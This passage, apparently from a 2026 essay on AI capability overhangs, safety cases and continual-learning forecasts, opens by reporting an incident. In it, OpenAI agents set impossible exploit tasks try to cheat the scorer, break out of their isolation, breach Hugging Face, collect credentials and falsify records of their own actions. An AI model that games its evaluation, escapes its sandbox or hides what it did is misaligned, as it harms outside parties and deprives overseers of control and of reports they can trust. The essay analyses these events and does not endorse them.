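Some of the flaws in ExploitGym don't allow a working exploit, and the trouble began when agents assigned these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task, but assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. Most of their joint work went into deceiving or altering that program, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

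The agents did things together that none of them could have done alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Copies of a model share its weaknesses, but these agents could divide the work and pass on what they learned.

The agents escaped their isolation through a previously unknown flaw in software they shared. Fortune (2026) reports that they then used a poorly secured service, run by a customer of another company, as a base. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they entered through the system that processes uploaded data, collected login credentials and moved through several internal groups of computers over a weekend. The agents could thus find flaws, exploit them and carry an attack through many stages. Unlike the models in AISI's simulation, they did not start with access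 to their target.

The agents' narrow aim limited the harm. They were looking for information about a test score, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and data on its platform, though they did reach some internal datasets and several credentials. Many of their runs also ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know, and activity on the message board fell sharply by the end of the next day. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected computers and replaced the credentials. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* says that the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

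Hugging Face discovered the attack through a combination of signals that stood out when a language model sorted its security alerts. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it didn't know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

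Smaller incidents had occurred earlier. OpenAI's technical report says that agents used the shared software to communicate in May and caused it to fail in early July. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

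The case supports the view that incomplete combinations appear first. The agents could carry out a serious intrusion, but they had a trivial goal, misunderstood how OpenAI would score them and left a huge record of their activity. They fell far short of a system that could take lasting control of a company's computers. The case also shows that early failures help only if someone recognises them and responds, which OpenAI did not do in time.

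A more basic objection is that visible failures are little guide to a system that has every skill, including the ability to stay hidden. Suppose that defenders detect 90 percent of clumsy intrusions but only 5 percent of careful ones. If there have been ten careful intrusions, there is a 60 percent chance that defenders have detected none of them. A record that contains only clumsy attacks is therefore weak evidence that all attacks are clumsy, and weaker still if a system can wait to attack until detection is unlikely.

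The July agents offer some evidence that the ability to hide actions also appears in an imperfect form first. They put a lot of work into falsifying the records of what they had done, and the investigators found such falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. All the cases they found were small. But the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and their data lacked a small part of the activity. They would also have been less likely to notice falsification that was done well.

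### Safety arguments that rest on a missing skill

Before Mythos Preview, AI models' weakness at exploiting software flaws was one reason not to worry too much about AI attacks. Engineers set out such reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a version for AI that uses an "inability argument", which is an argument that a model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

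*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute, shows how a developer could make this argument about software attacks. The developer lists the ways a model could cause serious harm, designs tasks that stand in for them, decides how to run the tests, and connects the results to the claim of safety. If every route to harm requires a certain skill and the model reliably lacks it, the model can't complete any of them.

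The reasoning is strong because it doesn't depend on what the model is trying to do, whether it is honest or how well its safeguards work. The overhang doesn't weaken it either, because however good a model is at finding flaws, it can't break in if it can't exploit them.

But the skill has to be one that the attack requires. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, scored 32 percent on ExploitBench's graded scale yet did not take full control with any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so with 20 on average. Judged by that test alone, it lacked the decisive skill, but UK AISI and CAISI saw it complete The Last Ones once in ten attempts. Attacking a weakly defended network evidently doesn't require the kind of exploit that attacking a modern browser does.

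The argument also fails if someone else can supply the skill, or if the tests understate what the model can do. In the ExploitBench results that Cheng and colleagues reported in May, only one model besides Mythos Preview took full control. It did so with two flaws, and only with the help of proprietary software built around it. AISI found that models kept getting further in its simulations as it let them generate more text, up to the limit it set. An attacker with more money might therefore get results that the testers never saw.

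Opus 4.6's missing skill was reassuring for about a month. Anthropic described the weakness in early March and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. By then, Carlini and colleagues had been testing the new model for roughly a month, so the description may have been out of date inside the company within days. Anthropic had not presented the weakness as a formal safety case, but a safety case based on it would have become invalid just as quickly.

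Testers did have early signs. Opus 4.6 had shown that it could exploit vulnerabilities, though it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, and AISI's estimate of the doubling time had fallen from eight months to 4.7. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models had shown sophisticated abilities throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 was a notable jump. These signs showed the direction of progress, but not when the skill would mature or how large the next step would be. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploitation was hard enough for it. ExploitBench, the clearest measure, shows the partial progress of Opus 4.6 step by step, but it appeared only after the announcement.

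Once a model has the missing skill, its developer needs another reason to call it safe. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could repair their software first. OpenAI relied on isolation in its July tests, but the isolation failed. Neither measure works for a model that anyone can download. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, came out just over three months after Mythos Preview. AISI estimates that the best downloadable models before Kimi K3 were four to seven months behind the leading closed models.

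In older industries, engineers keep a safety case up to date from a system's design until its retirement. For an AI model, even a review at each release may be too infrequent. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview. The earlier one completed three in ten of its attacks on The Last Ones and the later one completed six in ten, though no new model was released in between.

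## Predictions of what will follow when a named missing skill arrives

Forecasts by people who build AI or follow it closely are weaker evidence than experiments, because each is about a single event and forecasters often revise them before anyone can score them. But they address how a new skill would affect whole jobs and AI research, which the experiments don't. Forecasters most often name continual learning as the missing skill, and some of their predictions about it are now old enough to compare with what happened.

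### Why models forget what they learn at work

Language models can already learn within a conversation. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes writing essays with a model passage by passage. Its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad. They become good once he has rewritten a paragraph and shown it the result, but the model loses this feel for his style when the session ends. Users can leave notes for the next session, which Patel compares to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions.

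A model's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect each other. It stops learning after release because developers stop changing those weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, explains why they can't simply leave training switched on. New lessons tend to overwrite old ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting and first saw in small networks more than 35 years ago. Malicious users could also corrupt a model that learned from everyone who used it.

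Patel (2025) gives an example of this problem in a second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist told him that part of her job was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model could easily learn the task. Patel thinks this reply misses why people are useful. Her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and the next small task will be different again. In his view, building a training programme for each task is impractical, while a person can learn them all from a few remarks by a colleague.

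Continual learning fits the description of a lagging skill with a large overhang. A forum post, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, points out that models already have two forms of superhuman memory: the knowledge in their weights and the hundreds of pages they can hold in context at once. They lack a way to move what they learn from those pages into their weights.

### Patel's two forecasts

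In June 2025, Patel predicted "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once someone solves continual learning. His main reason was that AI systems can share what they learn. If 1,000 copies of a model each spend six months in a different office, the combined model gains 500 years of experience. Patel thought such a system might soon become a superintelligence even if its algorithms didn't improve further. He gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work on the job as well as a person by 2032.

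By December, Patel was stressing that the skill would come slowly. He expected it to develop the way learning from the prompt had. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and developers were still improving this ability more than five years later. He predicted that a company would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching human level would take another five to ten years.

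He also expected that the first company to make progress would not gain a runaway lead, because competitors would try the new feature, work out how it was done and improve on it slightly. Learning from use would also bring diminishing returns, since the millionth AI consultant is unlikely to see much that the others have missed. For illustration, suppose a model's error rate halves each time the number of working copies rises a thousandfold. The first 1,000 copies would then remove half of the errors, and the next 999,000 would remove only half of the rest.

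The two essays conflict less than their headlines suggest. The June essay also predicts that "a broken early version" will come first and that there will be plenty of warning, because companies have reason to release improvements quickly. The December essay still expects an enormous eventual effect from billions of AI workers that pool their knowledge. The essays still disagree about whether the value of the models will jump, and it isn't clear why it should if the skill arrives in stages.

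AI's usefulness can jump suddenly within a single job. Patel rated models at 5 out of 10 on simple tasks for his podcast. Suppose six months of feedback would take a human editor from 5 to 9. A model that retains a share r of what the human would learn would reach 5 + 4r. An employer who needs an 8 has no use for the model until r reaches 0.75, when it suddenly becomes useful. But other employers would settle for a 6 or a 7, and they can start using it when r is 0.25 or 0.5. Steady progress in r therefore brings AI into one job after another. Patel's June forecast is plausible for particular jobs, but his December forecast is a better guide to the economy as a whole.

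However, the December essay also gives a separate reason to expect a steep rise, which applies whichever skill comes last. Patel notes that people differ hugely in how much they add to intellectual work, and that the best contribute a disproportionate share of the value. Copies of a model are all about equally good. Comparing a model with the average worker therefore overstates its value at first, and that value could rise explosively when the model reaches the level of the best.

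The claim that no company will pull far ahead depends on companies releasing what they find. A company with a system that learns on the job could restrict access to it, as Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, and use it for its own research. Competitors would then have little to copy.

Patel's most useful evidence may be the record of earlier missing skills. He says people once thought that general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning would be enough for AGI, but models acquired all three and still could not do most jobs. If someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he says, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. He expects to say in 2030 that continual learning has come a long way but something else is missing. If he is right, the lack of continual learning is one of a series of bottlenecks, and removing it will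 expose the next one before the full overhang takes effect.

### Reasons to expect it sooner

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with most of the June essay in a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025). But he gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He argued that AI will first become superhuman at programming, which will speed up AI research and bring ideas that seem likely to arrive in 2032 forward to 2028.

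Kokotajlo also expected the skill to arrive in stages. In *AI 2027*, developers retrain their models on fresh data, including records of real work, first every week and later every day. In the middle of 2027, a more elegant method replaces this retraining. The stages are the same as in Patel's December forecast, but they take months instead of years. An unsigned comment under the December essay roughly estimates that if continual learning is still 5 to 15 years away when AI takes over the programming and much of the analysis, the wait could shrink to one to three years.

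The same commenter suggests AI may work around the missing skill. Tens of thousands of copies could collect data at work, notice which skills they lacked, and build their own training exercises. Together they might learn a new job faster than a person, even if they needed a thousand times as much data. This wouldn't work for a skill like winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies to a thousand different wars.

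Ryan Greenblatt, whose reply Mowshowitz also quotes, doubts that AI lacks a whole kind of ability. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) already does. In his view, AI does this worse because it judges its own work less reliably and learns less from each experience. Both are differences of degree, and both were improving. Greenblatt added that for most useful tasks in 2025, something else was holding models back, such as confusion in the middle of a long job. On that view, better learning would bring only moderate gains until the other weaknesses were fixed too.

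Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argued for a leap, saying that this looks like the kind of limitation that holds until "someone discovers a magic trick". His example was training models to reason step by step. Patel observes that two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, although the method looks simple in hindsight. Mowshowitz thinks most of that time went into finding the idea and committing to it, and that implementing it took about four months. Both sides can use this history, since outsiders get little notice before such a trick works, but competitors can catch up within months once they know what it is.

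### What had arrived by late 2026

By early 2026, developers had several partial substitutes, three of which Transformer describes. They can add small trainable layers to a frozen model (low-rank adaptation), which works for modest changes but not for whole new skills. They can let the model look things up in an outside database. They can also give it a very long prompt, and some models could take in the equivalent of about 25 novels.

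Google's researchers had gone further and changed the design of the model itself. Their Titans system, from December 2024, adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, combines fast layers that change at once with slow layers that protect older knowledge. The model they built with it beat standard designs on several tests, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, several hundred times fewer than outsiders estimate for Gemini 3 Pro. The tests also did not measure whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said the method probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

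Downes's *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) discusses a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues on a model that adjusts its own weights. The difficult part is working out which of its 27 billion parameters to change. The researchers gave the model a damaged version of itself to repair, and found that larger models did this better. Downes thinks people may come to see the paper as a turning point, but repairing deliberate damage is still far from learning an employer's preferences over six months.

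In August 2026, Patel doubted in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that AI could do whole jobs as well as people while it had to rely on notes files between sessions. On 24 November, Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models still lacked basic learning abilities. He said GPT-6 could solve famous mathematics problems but couldn't work as his video editor.

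This record counts against the most optimistic forecast. According to Transformer, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had predicted that 2026 would be the year "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". If Patel is right about GPT-6, that was too early, though he is only one user and has argued the point for a year and a half. The record fits the forecast of gradual stages better, since one partial method has followed another and none has transformed the models' usefulness. The forecast of a jump in value can't be tested yet, because it was about what happens when the skill is good enough.

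### Why Patel changed his mind

In December 2025, Patel found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build AGI. Eleven months later, he had accepted a version of that idea. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030 at the latest, and thinks 2027 is plausible.

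Continual learning had not arrived in the meantime. Patel changed his mind because AI had improved at mathematics, where it was already strong. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics that models do best, because it rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and because researchers can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient.

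Patel also answers the objection that AI lacks a deeper skill. The philosopher Toby Ord had written that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, which had looked essential. He thinks it matters even less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and have little interest in theory for its own sake.

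Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty is in finding a good measure to improve, one that a model can't satisfy by cheating. Patel replied with examples such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. These are reasonable measures, but there is still little evidence that AI can use them to invent something. In Epoch AI's test, the models that had not seen the human training method fell far short of it.

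If Patel's newer view is right, a system that is very good at AI research but poor at learning on the job could help build a successor that is good at both. The ability to learn on the job would then improve faster and faster, and forecasts based on its past progress would give dates that are too late.

Other forecasters still disagree widely. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a discussion between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil on whether AI will be better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent and expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil put it at about 20 percent, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Both have thought about the question for years, so their disagreement is a reason not to rely on any single date. They agreed that even a chance of about 20 percent justifies serious preparation.

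### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a jump for a different reason in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that installing the AI systems of the next few years would take companies a lot of work, and that before they had finished, developers would produce a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company like a new employee and needs no special installation. The economic value of AI could then jump, because companies that had made little use of weak systems would make full use of a strong one.

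Suppose a weak system would save a firm 20 percent of its costs but takes two years to install, while a drop-in worker would save 60 percent and takes no time to install. If the drop-in worker arrives after one year, the firm's savings go straight from 0 to 60 percent. If it arrives after three years, they rise to 20 percent first and then to 60. A manager who expects the drop-in worker within a year has a good reason not to start installing the weak system, which makes the jump more likely.

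In this mechanism, the jump comes from how long installation takes, so it doesn't need a gate or a leap in any skill, and the AI can improve smoothly throughout. Only economic value jumps, since anyone can test the weaker systems while companies are slow to adopt them.

Programming has gone against the forecast. Google DeepMind, for example, let AI write most of its production code before a drop-in worker was available. Programmers already worked with text files and automatic tests, so weak systems were easy to install and produced value early.

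The forecast is still open elsewhere, but Patel disputes its premise. He calls blaming slow installation "cope", an excuse for the skills that models lack. He quotes Steven Byrnes, who argues that AGI could fit into the economy straight away, as skilled immigrants do. If models were like people on a server, Patel argues, companies would find them easier to take on than new staff, because the models could read a company's files in minutes and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself.

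If installation is the obstacle, a firm that makes the effort should already benefit greatly from today's AI, and competitors should copy it. If skills are missing, even the most determined firm will benefit little. Epoch AI is about as willing and expert an employer as one could find, yet even the best models fell well short of its standard, which supports Patel's view that skills are missing. Both explanations imply that a true drop-in AI worker would spread quickly.

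### A missing kind of AI

Byrnes's own forecast is about a new kind of AI rather than a single skill. He doubts that language models will ever become superintelligent, and expects that an AI with a learning method more like the brain's will. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guessed that only 0 to 30 person-years of research might separate a version of this AI that looks irrelevant from one that far surpasses people. If the work could be divided perfectly, 30 person-years would take ten researchers three years and a hundred researchers less than four months.

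When a language model gains a missing skill, the overhang lies in its other skills, which it keeps, so we can roughly estimate how strong it will be from today's test scores. A new kind of AI would have to learn those skills. Its overhang would lie in the large data centres, collected data, and existing AI systems that it could use as tools. We can't predict when a new kind of AI would arrive by measuring the weaknesses of language models, because it isn't the next step on any of their trends.

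Greenblatt has calculated how large this inheritance could be. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expects the largest training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, which is more than 3,000 times as many. If a new method learned as much as a person does from the same experience and computation, the first large training run to use it could produce something vastly superhuman.

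Because the result would be so extreme, he expects, perhaps unlike Byrnes, that AI will fall short of human learning efficiency for some time, or match it only by using much more computation for each experience. He thinks AI will more likely compensate by practising on far more data, and will fully automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people. A brain-like method would then arrive in a world that already had very powerful AI. This agrees with his reply to Byrnes that a new method would first appear in weak and expensive versions.

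Greenblatt's path seems more likely while language models keep improving as fast as they did in 2026. But his argument relies on people noticing the early versions, and Byrnes expects these to look unimpressive. Some well-known researchers are working outside the main approach, including Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence and that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". At least this attempt is in the open, since Oak Lab has made its aims public and is talking to investors.

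### How long AI stays near human level

All these forecasts bear on how long AI takes to go from roughly matching people to far exceeding them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues in *The Problem* (2025) that human ability is not a ceiling for AI. That argument doesn't settle whether AI will stay near human level for a month or a decade before surpassing it.

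A decade would give developers time to watch systems of roughly human ability try to deceive them or escape, and to repair the faults while a failure was still survivable. They could also set thousands of copies to work on making the next generation safe. Automated AI research would shorten this period. Patel expects it to fit about six years of progress, as much as came between GPT-3 and GPT-6, into one year. If going from human level to far beyond it would take five years at the old pace, it would then take ten months, and a safety study that needed a year would finish too late.

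Extra years help only if what people learn in them still applies later. A system that can't yet succeed in escaping control has a reason to behave well, so its good conduct is weak evidence of how a stronger successor would behave. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warned that continual learning, in which models go on learning after release, may make earlier safety tests invalid. A company could test a system at human level, put it to work and find months later that experience had turned it into something the company had never tested.

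If learning on the job is the last skill to reach human level, AI may never be roughly human-level in all its skills at the same time. People would then have to spend the years of preparation working with the uneven systems that exist before that skill matures, including today's.
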